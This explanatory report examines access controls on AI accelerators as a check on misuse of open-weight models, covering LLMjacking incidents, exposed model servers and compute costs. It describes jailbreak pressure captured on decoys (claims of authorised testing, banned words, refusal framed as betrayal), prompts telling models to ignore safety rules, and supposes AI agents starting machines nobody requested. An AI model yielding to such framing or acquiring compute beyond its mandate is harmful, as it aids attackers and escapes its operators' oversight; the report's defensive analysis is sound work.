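# Access controls on AI accelerators and the misuse of open-weight models

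## Accelerators, model weights and who controls access to them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Access controls on accelerators are the rules and technical measures that decide who may buy, rent or use them, such as identity checks at cloud companies, export licences and functions built into the chip. Governments have so far used these controls mostly against rival states. A newer argument for them concerns open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot monitor how people use their copies or take them back, so the chips are one of the few things that someone misusing the model still has to get from somebody else.

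### Chips, weights and three kinds of computation

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number, called a weight. To produce a single word, a computer performs multiplications and additions with billions of these weights. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens, suit this work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs.

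*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) catalogues accelerators ranging from very low-power embedded chips to data-centre chips. Disputes over access mainly concern data-centre chips, which include Nvidia's H100 and H200, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and their competitors. New generations replace old ones quickly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the H100 as approaching the end of its life, although analysts still use it as the unit for counting accelerators. A frontier accelerator is a chip of the fastest generation on sale.

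People use these chips for training, fine-tuning and inference. Training creates the weights. The model processes an enormous amount of text or images, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, which changes the same weights but takes much less computing. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights.

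Running one copy of a large model (inference) takes few chips compared with training it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it takes perhaps a few dozen. In total, though, inference uses more compute (computing power available for AI work) than training, because a developer trains a model once and customers then use it around the clock. They cite a 2021 estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Someone who misuses an open-weight model gets the trained model without paying for the training, and needs compute only for inference and perhaps a little fine-tuning.

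### Where the safeguards sit

Developers put safeguards, which are measures against harmful use, in two places. One is the model's weights. A developer fine-tunes the model to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so any copy of the weights file includes the safeguard.

A hosted model, which people can reach only through its provider's servers, has other safeguards. Requests come from known accounts, and filters may check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it goes out. The provider keeps records, can suspend accounts, and can alter or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

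Running downloaded weights removes every safeguard that a hosted service applies, and it takes no skill in defeating filters, because the filters run on the provider's servers and the requests no longer go there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and other components. An open-weight release gives users the model. Developers may publish a filter with it, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who holds the weights can trivially disable the filter. This is true whether the machine is the user's own, rented or hijacked, as long as the user decides what software runs on it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a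 month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that people run open-weight models either locally or through an inference provider, a company that hosts the model for them. The provider can choose to filter content and keep records, but a customer who objects can take the same model elsewhere.

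Refusals built into a model's weights remain until someone changes the weights. An unrestricted model has had its refusals removed and runs without outside filters or monitoring, so it does what its user asks. This differs from a misaligned model, which itself pursues or favours harmful ends, whatever the user wants. Openness also has benefits. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier.

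### Who holds the accelerators

The world's stock of AI compute has passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. To add up different types of chip, Epoch AI divides each type's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the job.

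Epoch AI estimates from company disclosures and analysts' figures that five technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Combined with the estimate of total capacity, this implies that others owned more than four million H100-equivalents.

Part of the remainder belongs to smaller clouds that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds. CoreWeave is the largest. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI counts at least dozens more. Chinese companies hold another part, some of it smuggled past US export controls. Ordinary firms buy accelerators to keep their data private or to have more control, and national laboratories use them for science. Governments also back "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies appear to own most of the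 resulting machines. Universities and governments used to hold a larger share. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), publicly owned machines fell from about 60% of total performance in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Home users have gaming cards, which cannot serve a frontier model efficiently to many people. Even so, Sastry and colleagues worried in 2024 that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough to weaken export rules that exempt them.

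The companies that use accelerators often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Many smaller customers also rent. Cloud providers can see who is paying and can switch off the service, which is why many proposals for control start with them.

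### Five routes to the chips

A misuser can get compute in five ways. Four of them can involve third-party compute, meaning accelerators owned or rented by someone other than the person who uses them.

| Route | A plain example | Who is placed to notice or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen cloud account | A thief gets hold of a design firm's cloud login and starts accelerators on the firm's bill. | The cloud company; the firm, once it looks at its bill |
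| An exposed or breached server | A university laboratory leaves a server open to the internet, and a stranger runs a model on it. | The laboratory |
| An ordinary rental | A customer opens an account with a small GPU cloud, pays the list price and loads an unrestricted model. | The GPU cloud |
| Owned chips | A fraud ring buys a server and runs it in a back office. | The seller, up to the moment of sale |
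| An AI agent that acquires compute unaided | A model set to work on a company's systems starts extra machines that nobody asked for. | The company; its cloud provider |

Who can block misuse depends on how someone gains access to the accelerators. A know-your-customer check, which requires the seller to verify who a customer is, applies directly to a renter. If the account is stolen, the seller verified the victim before the theft. Some thieves want the victim's access to hosted models rather than bare accelerators, which is commonly called LLMjacking. The model provider's filters still apply in that case. An exposed laboratory server has no seller to carry out a check. An AI agent will in practice use a credential or an open machine, but no human customer has made a decision that anyone could question beforehand.

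Sastry and colleagues treat theft as a minor difficulty because owners can easily expel intruders once they detect them. That argument depends heavily on how soon they do so, since an intruder who stays unnoticed for a month gets a month of computing.

### Why chips attract regulators

The general argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from the same 2024 paper, which compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI, and relies on four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. A standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever possesses them can disconnect other users, and a chip doing one person's work is unavailable for another's, whereas copying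 a file deprives nobody of the original. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Finally, they come from very few makers. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC depends, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability, and publishing the model removes most of its remaining excludability.

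Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposing that compute providers should secure their compute, keep records, verify customers and, in some cases, cut them off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts the reasoning but warns that it will not hold indefinitely, because chipmaking will not stay so concentrated, and that the hardware mechanisms regulators most want still need years of development.

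Sastry and colleagues, however, made this argument about training frontier models, which takes very large numbers of chips, and the law has tended to have the same focus. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A person who downloads a finished model does no training on that scale. Sastry and colleagues expect compute governance to work less well on small deployments, especially where the weights are already public, and they advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone. Extending their case to the misuse of open-weight models therefore requires a separate argument.

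### The argument in four premises

That argument can be set out as follows, with the sections that test each premise.

1. Capable open-weight models exist. Casper and colleagues, relying on estimates from 2024 and 2025, put them 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* speaks of "several months". "How much compute a strong open-weight model needs" looks at the models themselves.
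2. People can remove the safeguards in the weights. "How easily a model's refusals can be removed" examines the methods and their cost, and "Misaligned models and agents that acquire compute" turns to models that do harm without being asked.
3. Running such a model at harmful scale takes scarce chips. This is again a question for "How much compute a strong open-weight model needs".
4. Someone can control access to those chips. "How cloud accounts and AI servers are hijacked" and the part on agents test this from the misuser's side. The sections on customer checks, on controls built into the chip and on limits to sale and export test it from the regulator's. "What restricting access protects and what it costs" then asks whether control is worth its price.

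The case for access controls on accelerators depends on all four premises. If open-weight models had weak capabilities, there would be little to misuse, and if their refusals couldn't be removed, a stranger's copy would be about as safe as the developer's. Controls on data centres would stop nobody if a dangerous model ran well on a laptop. They would mostly inconvenience honest customers if thieves could always find a server without access controls.

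How much computing "harmful scale" requires depends on the harm. A fraud operation that keeps up conversations with a hundred thousand people needs many copies of a model running at once, and so does an attacker who uses AI agents to attack thousands of computer networks. Someone who wants a single dangerous document needs only one copy for an afternoon. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen, where the design can spread widely even if it took little computing to produce.

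## How cloud accounts and AI servers are hijacked

In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security software company, reported that an intruder had broken into a business's cloud account and looked for language models to use at the business's expense. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) gave the practice its name. Journalists and security companies now use the word for three different acts, some of which matter much more than others to the misuse of open-weight models.

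An intruder may use the victim's account to send requests to a hosted model, where the provider's safeguards still apply. They may also find a server on which the owner already runs an open-weight model and send requests to that model. No provider's safeguards apply there, but the model will still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse, unless the owner chose a model without refusals. Alternatively, the intruder may take over the victim's accelerators and install a model on them, including one whose refusals someone has removed.

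| What the intruder does | Who picked the model | Filters and monitoring outside the model | Refusals in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a hosted model on the victim's account | The provider | Still in place | Still in place |
| Uses a model server that the victim runs | The victim | Usually none | As the victim left them |
| Installs a model on the victim's accelerators | The intruder | None | Gone, if the intruder wants |

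News coverage rarely separates these acts. Most of the large sums in it concern hosted models.

### From a calculation to real bills

The intruder Brucato described broke into an outdated web application and stole cloud credentials from it. The intruder's software could test credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the model services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It ran no ordinary prompts during these tests and checked whether the victim kept a record of prompts. Brucato also found traces of a reverse proxy, a program that passes many users' requests through a pool of accounts without showing the users any credentials. This suggested that the intruder meant to sell access.

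Brucato calculated that an intruder could, in the worst case, cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, but did not describe a victim who had received such a bill. Amazon's limit for the model in question was 500,000 tokens a minute (a token is a fragment of a word, and providers bill by the token). At an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. An intruder who reached the limit in four of Amazon's regions at once would cost the victim $46,080 a day.

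Within months, intruders began enabling models themselves as well as using those the victim had already enabled, according to Sysdig findings reported in CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*. More expensive models could push the daily cost above $100,000, and on a single day in July 2024 Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service. Permiso, another security company, set up a decoy cloud account, which thieves used to run chatbots for sexual role-play. SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that they got around the hosted models' refusals, so a provider's safeguards, which stay in place after this kind of theft, don't always prevent misuse.

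*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 2 November, describes several incidents that year handled by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before the intruders lost access, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Charges to actual customers are much better evidence than a calculation from quotas. They show how large a loss can be, but they give no basis for estimating a typical one, because companies hire Mandiant after something has gone badly wrong. Google also sells security services to the people it is warning.

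### The stages of an intrusion

Most of these intrusions begin with a stolen credential. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that in Mandiant's cases this was usually a key for an automated account, an access token for GitHub (a site where programmers store code) or the token that keeps a user logged in. One group collected keys that developers had accidentally published with their code. Another ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing a live login token, which let the group bypass passwords and second login checks. Google found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

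A stolen credential often permits very little, so the intruder next looks for wider permissions. Sysdig's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs one such case. On 28 November 2025 an intruder found working keys to a company's Amazon account in a publicly readable storage folder, next to data for an AI application. The keys gave permission to change a small automated program that ran with administrator rights, and eight minutes after the theft the intruder had administrator access. The intruder then acted through 19 identities within the account and created a new administrator, so that closing one route would leave others open. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote much of the code, because the intruder worked so fast and referred to accounts and a code repository that do not exist.

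The intruder can then order computing power from the cloud company in the victim's name. In the November 2025 case, the intruder first checked that the victim kept no record of prompts, then used nine hosted models from several developers. The intruder next asked Amazon five times for one of its most powerful GPU machines, but each request failed because Amazon had none free. A sixth request, for an older machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips at $32.77 an hour, succeeded. The intruder shut the machine down after five minutes, at a charge of less than three dollars. Brucato and Clark could not tell why the intruder shut it down, or whether the plan was to train a model or to resell the machine.

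This intruder couldn't get the more powerful machine because Amazon was short of chips. Administrator access let the intruder order from Amazon as the victim could, but only what Amazon had available. At $32.77 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about 127 such machines for a day, or roughly 1,000 A100s, but nothing in Mandiant's cases suggests that a thief has obtained hardware on that scale. The one bill of nearly a million dollars that Help Net Security breaks down was for tokens from hosted models.

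In April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). SiliconANGLE does not report what the attacker ran on them. Attackers can use stolen GPU time to mine cryptocurrency, serve paying customers or train a model as easily as to run an unrestricted model, so the theft alone is weak evidence of AI misuse.

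Owners often discover a hijacking from the bill. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been switched off in the victim's cloud account. The victim can then owe a large sum within minutes or hours. Owners therefore tend to notice heavy use, which supports the view of Sastry and colleagues that theft is a minor difficulty because owners can expel intruders. But this applies only to intruders who spend a lot. Someone who runs one eight-chip machine costs a large firm about $790 a day, which is much easier to overlook.

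### Who buys stolen access

Most of this theft is for money. Google's investigators say some groups break into accounts and others run "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access to models and resell it. One of these services offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google infers from the price that the service can profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers used a victim's account to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly a million dollars. Covering that bill would take more than 16,000 of the service's monthly subscriptions.

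The service has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the stolen keys. The sellers therefore need a steady supply of new keys, and some hacking groups specialise in providing them. UNC6780, Google's label for a criminal group that hides malicious code in software packages, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Google expects thieves to favour this trade over cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on a victim's machines, because resale brings in cash faster.

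The resale market matters less to the misuse of open-weight models than its size suggests. Its customers mostly want cheap access to commercial models, which still have the provider's filters. They do gain anonymity, because the provider's records lead to the victim. If the provider bans the account, customers keep their access because the reseller switches to another stolen key.

The trade is relevant to whether compute is scarce for people who intend harm. Google's analysts, quoted by Help Net Security, call the cost of premium models and high-performance compute "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Demand is probably growing, too. The 16 November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Such a framework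 calls a model far more often than a person typing prompts does. If attackers already find compute expensive, controls on it would hurt them, but the expense also gives them a reason to steal it.

### Servers left open to the internet

Attackers can use some compute without stealing credentials. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. It normally accepts requests only from that machine, but an owner can make it reachable from the internet by changing one setting, and it has no built-in login. In a 293-day search, researchers at the security company SentinelOne and at Censys, which maps machines on the internet, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News.

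The number of servers a misuser could rely on is much smaller. Of the hosts, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000, or 13%, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total. About 5,000 hosts combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%.

Most of them also run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts, and smaller models were nearly as common. Of the compression formats recorded, 72% stored each weight in four bits, which shrinks a model of 14 billion weights to about seven gigabytes, small enough for a good gaming card. An intruder who collected a thousand such servers would have a thousand weak models. These might be good enough for spam or phishing messages, but the intruder could not easily combine the servers to run one very large model. Exposed GPU monitoring tools sometimes reveal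 larger machines, as discussed in "How much compute a strong open-weight model needs".

SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety rules. There may be more, because the researchers could see only the instructions that a server disclosed. But 201 is only about one host in 870, and such instructions do not remove the refusals from the weights. The researchers were more worried that the model could call other software on 48% of the hosts. A stranger who reaches one of those servers may be able to read the owner's files or run programs as well as generate text.

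To measure how many strangers use open AI servers, which the survey was not designed to do, security companies set up decoys that look like carelessly configured AI systems and record whoever connects. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel traced part of the traffic to a chain of three operations. One scanned the internet for open AI servers, another tested the servers found, usually two to eight hours later, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. But by late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign targeting the connectors that link models to a company's files and databases. Those attackers seemed to want a way into the company's network more than its computing power.

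Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reported in October 2026 that Symantec's decoy had logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The log counts attempts on a decoy, which has no real owner to harm. Automated scanners visit almost anything on the internet, so the total is weak evidence of how often intruders get useful work out of someone's server. Pillar, Symantec and the other companies that run decoys also sell protection against what the decoys record, and Pillar's post ends with a pitch for its product.

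On 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to a model server that Sysdig was watching, apparently believing it was free to use. The tool sent its full instructions with each request, so Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, could describe how it worked. The tool used the model to identify the software on a target machine, match it to known flaws, write code to exploit them and search captured files for passwords. Its developer added stages during the first session, which lasted eight and a half hours, and returned two days later with a larger version. All the targets were on private practice networks. Clark concedes that the purpose might have been legitimate, although taking the computing power was not.

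That tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models, which an Ollama server cannot supply, so the developer had evidently replaced a paid service with a free one. Another was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed, so the developer wanted an unrestricted model and hoped to find one already installed.

*Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators whom Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, caught doing similar things between March and May 2026. One directed an autonomous hacking agent at a real French auction site, but the decoy blocked the attempt. Another loaded definitions for 150 hacking tools and named no target. The third was preparing a coding agent to reverse-engineer websites. That summer, Symantec captured more ambitious instructions for the model to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency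 miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy did not carry them out. The section "Misaligned models and agents that acquire compute" covers agents that break into systems without such orders.

In several of these cases the operators tried to keep the model from refusing. The developer in Sysdig's case repeated at every stage that the work was an authorised security test. The instructions that Symantec captured banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies and presented any refusal as a betrayal. An intruder on someone else's model server avoids the provider's filters, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Installing a different model that doesn't refuse would solve that problem.

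### Intruders who install their own model

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had observed intruders deploying open-weight models inside cloud environments they had already breached. Its analysts suspect UNC6508, a group they link to China. According to SiliconANGLE, running the model there kept commercial providers from monitoring the group's prompts. It also gave the group computing power it had not paid for.

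UNC6508 is an espionage group with no obvious interest in resale. Google has traced its attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023 (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). The group repeatedly targeted REDCap, software that hospitals and universities use to manage research data. In one case it installed malware that collected passwords and survived software upgrades, then used an administrator's account to forward selected emails to itself. It also routed its traffic through machines in the United States to make it look ordinary. Some of these intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

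This case is the closest to the misuse that access controls are meant to prevent, but few details are public. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Ticong identifies the model, the number of accelerators or the task, and neither reports that the group had removed the model's refusals. Google has described its attribution as a suspicion. Help Net Security's and Muncaster's accounts of Mandiant's 2026 incidents contain no comparable case, and neither do Sysdig's reports. The intruder who briefly ran eight A100s in November 2025 and the one who started GPU machines in April 2026 might each have loaded a model, but nobody has shown that either did, so the confirmed total is this one reported set of intrusions.

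There are two plausible reasons why the number is so low. The first is that most thieves want money, and their customers pay for the best commercial models, which already run on the provider's servers. Setting up an open-weight model takes extra work and the result sells for less, though a spy who wants privacy has a better reason to do it. The second is that investigators may miss such cases. Stolen use of a hosted model produces token charges and a record at the provider, whereas a privately installed model looks like any other job on a GPU machine. In a laboratory that runs such jobs all day, people might not ask whose it is. A single case is too little to tell how much each reason contributes, but the group stayed hidden for over a year, which makes the second hard to dismiss.

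### What owners can do

An owner can prevent most of the incidents above with ordinary measures, though no single measure prevents them all. The simplest is authentication, which requires proof of identity before a server answers. Cohen and Fogel expect it to end opportunistic attacks like those of the marketplace they traced, and it would also keep out strangers who connect to open Ollama servers. A placeholder key that the owner forgets to replace is not enough. One of Zenity Labs' decoys accepted such a key, and the visitor supplied it.

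Authentication does not stop someone who holds a valid credential, so security companies recommend credentials that expire quickly. The intrusion of November 2025 began with permanent keys left in a public folder, and expired keys would not have worked. But short-lived credentials help only if the thief cannot get new ones. In 2025 a group that Google labels UNC6426 stole a developer's GitHub token and used it to reach an automated account, which the victim's Amazon account trusted and supplied with temporary credentials. The role behind those credentials had such broad permissions that the group could use them to give itself administrator access, all in less than 72 hours (The Hacker News, *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access*, 2026). UNC6426 stole and destroyed data and is not known to have run any AI models, but the same access would have let it order accelerators.

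So the permissions behind a credential matter as much as its lifetime. If the account in the November 2025 case had not been able to alter a program that had administrator rights, the intruder would have had to find another way to gain those rights. Owners can also set limits that apply regardless of a user's permissions. Amazon lets an organisation block certain models and types of machine across all its accounts. A design firm that never trains models could block eight-GPU machines so that a thief with its credentials could not start one, though a university that needs such machines doesn't have this option. Leaving AI services switched off is weak protection, since Mandiant's intruders turned them on, and in 2024 Brucato described the cloud companies' approval forms as a speed bump.

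A spending cap stops a service once its charges reach a set amount. In the theft of nearly a million dollars in under eight hours, charges grew by about $2,000 a minute, so a daily cap of $10,000 would have ended it after roughly five minutes. The cap must cut off the service automatically, because an emailed alert may go unread until morning. But the cutoff also stops the service for the company's own customers, so many firms will prefer to risk a large bill. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to raise the cap, unless the company sets it where the hijacked account cannot change it. A cap high enough for a research laboratory's normal work would also let one hijacked machine run for months.

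It is harder to assign responsibility when the server is in someone's home. A cloud company can switch off a server that a customer has left open. SentinelOne notes that nobody can do the same for a computer on a home connection, and its researchers could not tell what kind of network nearly a fifth of the exposed hosts were on. Many owners may not know that their server is public. Clark adds that advice to watch a server's logs helps only attentive owners, who would probably have closed the server already.

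Workload alerts are the measure best suited to a case like UNC6508's. They flag unusual activity on the machines, such as a GPU running a job that belongs to no known project, so they can work even when the login was valid and the bill looks normal. Ticong advises research institutions to match every unexplained use of accelerators to an approved project and a named person, and to treat any use they cannot match as a possible break-in. This takes staff time, and it works badly where researchers share accounts or start jobs without telling anyone. Replacing a stolen credential does not remove a model that the intruder has already installed, so the owner also has to look for unfamiliar servers, scheduled jobs and administrator accounts.

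## How much compute a strong open-weight model needs

An intruder who wants to install a model on someone else's machine, as UNC6508 did, has to find a machine with enough memory to hold it. A strong open-weight model usually needs a server with eight data-centre accelerators. Such a server rents for roughly $500 to $1,200 a day and can run dozens of AI agents at once. The third premise of the case for access controls is that harmful use takes scarce chips. Whether it does depends mostly on how many agents or conversations the misuser has to run at once.

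### Memory, arithmetic and bandwidth

A machine that runs a model quickly has to keep all the weights in fast memory. Multiplying the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, by the bytes that each one occupies gives the space required. Developers often publish a model in several versions, with two bytes (16 bits), one byte or half a byte per parameter. The smaller versions lose some precision. The machine also needs working memory for each conversation, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read instead of processing the whole conversation again for each new token. This gives the first rule:

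memory ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × working memory per conversation

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are the active parameters. The server still has to hold every expert in memory, since the next token may need any of them, as Spheron's *Mistral API pricing vs self hosted LLMs* explains. The saving is in arithmetic. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

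arithmetic per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Accelerators can multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from memory. To produce a token they have to fetch all the active parameters, and they cannot start the next token of a conversation until they have finished the last. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second, therefore limits the speed of a single conversation:

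tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

When a server handles many conversations together, it can read a parameter once and use it for several conversations. This increases total output but slows each conversation.

### A trillion parameters on one server

The French company Mistral AI published the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. About 52 billion of them are active for each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on Mistral's technical description. Each token uses four of the 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Mistral claims the highest score of any Western open-weight model on one general ability index but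 acknowledges that Chinese models score higher.

At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes (TB). Eight H200s with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory each have 1.128 TB in total, so the model fits with 78 GB to spare. The software that runs the model needs part of that. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, allows roughly 5% on top of the weights for Mistral's previous large model. The same allowance here would leave about 25 GB for conversations. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 525 GB, or closer to 590 GB with the scaling factors that 4-bit formats usually store beside them, which leaves about 500 GB for conversations.

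The number of agents that fit in this space depends on the working memory per token, the least certain number in the calculation. ApX, a site with a hardware calculator, gives 69 kilobytes for the previous model, Large 3, but the memory total on the same page implies a number more than fifty times higher. The lower number is plausible for Large 4 if it compresses its working memory the way Mistral's newer small model does. An agent working with 100,000 tokens of instructions, notes and results would then need about 7 GB. The server could hold three such agents with 8-bit weights and about 70 with 4-bit weights. If the higher number is right, it could hold only one, even with 4-bit weights.

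Seventy agents would also run at a useful speed. Each H200 can read about 4.8 TB from memory per second, so eight can read 38.4 TB. With 8-bit weights, a single conversation could produce at most about 740 tokens per second. With 70 agents, each round of tokens, one per agent, uses about 90% of the experts if the model spreads tokens evenly among them. The server must then read about 1 TB per round, including the agents' working memory, so it can complete at most 38 rounds per second. If delays halve that, each agent still produces about 19 tokens per second, faster than most people read, and the server produces about 115 million tokens a day. Memory bandwidth limits the speed more than arithmetic does. Each token takes about 104 billion operations, and at their peak rate the eight chips could perform enough for 150,000 tokens per second.

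The GPU marketplace io.net quotes about $2.49 an hour for an H100 in its *Prometheus Grafana for GPU monitoring complete setup guide*, or $478 a day for eight. The company claims to be 40% to 60% cheaper than the large clouds, so eight would cost about $800 to $1,200 a day there. H200s have more memory and usually cost somewhat more. At these prices, an agent costs between $7 and $17 a day.

Honest users seldom save money by renting a server to run the model themselves. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a hosted price of $2.10 per million output tokens. At that price, as much output as the server produces in a day would cost about $240, plus a charge for input that could be substantial for agents with long histories. Spheron also rents out GPUs and so has an incentive to recommend them, yet it concludes that the reason to run Mistral's earlier open models oneself is control over data,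 not cost. A misuser who rents a server is therefore paying mainly to avoid the hosted service's filters and records.

### How much harm one server can do

Large 4 needs eight chips to run, whereas Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a large model would need a few dozen. Someone who wants a single dangerous document needs those eight chips for an afternoon, at a cost of a few hundred dollars at most, so no plausible chip shortage would stop them.

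A fraud operation could keep up conversations with a hundred thousand people using three servers. If each person receives twenty replies a day of a hundred tokens each, the operation has to generate 200 million tokens a day. Two servers could do that, and the third would provide capacity to process the victims' messages. The three would cost at most about four cents per victim per day. The operation could probably use a smaller and cheaper model, because friendly chat does not require the best one.

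Attacks by AI agents on thousands of computer networks need far more compute. An attacker who runs one agent against each of 5,000 networks at once would need 72 servers with a total of 576 chips, at $36,000 to $86,000 a day. Some criminal groups and most states could pay that, but a cloud company would probably notice a new customer who ordered so much. An attacker with only one server could still attack the networks 70 at a time. If each attack took a day, the campaign would last more than ten weeks instead of one day, and defenders could use that time to spot the method and fix the flaws it relied on.

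Scarce compute is a real obstacle to attacks that need many capable agents at once, a weak obstacle to text-based fraud, and hardly any obstacle to misuse that needs only a single answer from the model.

### Home cards and older chips

A good gaming card has 24 GB of memory and reads that memory at about 1 TB per second. It could run a 4-bit model with 14 billion parameters, such as the largest of the small models released with Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, at up to about 140 tokens per second. Such models are much weaker than Large 4, which would take about 25 of these cards to hold at 4 bits.

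A larger model can run partly from the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheap but slow. Thunder Compute says users who ran Mistral Small 4, a 119-billion-parameter model, this way on a 24 GB card got fewer than ten tokens per second. The company considers that speed useless for conversation but adequate for overnight jobs.

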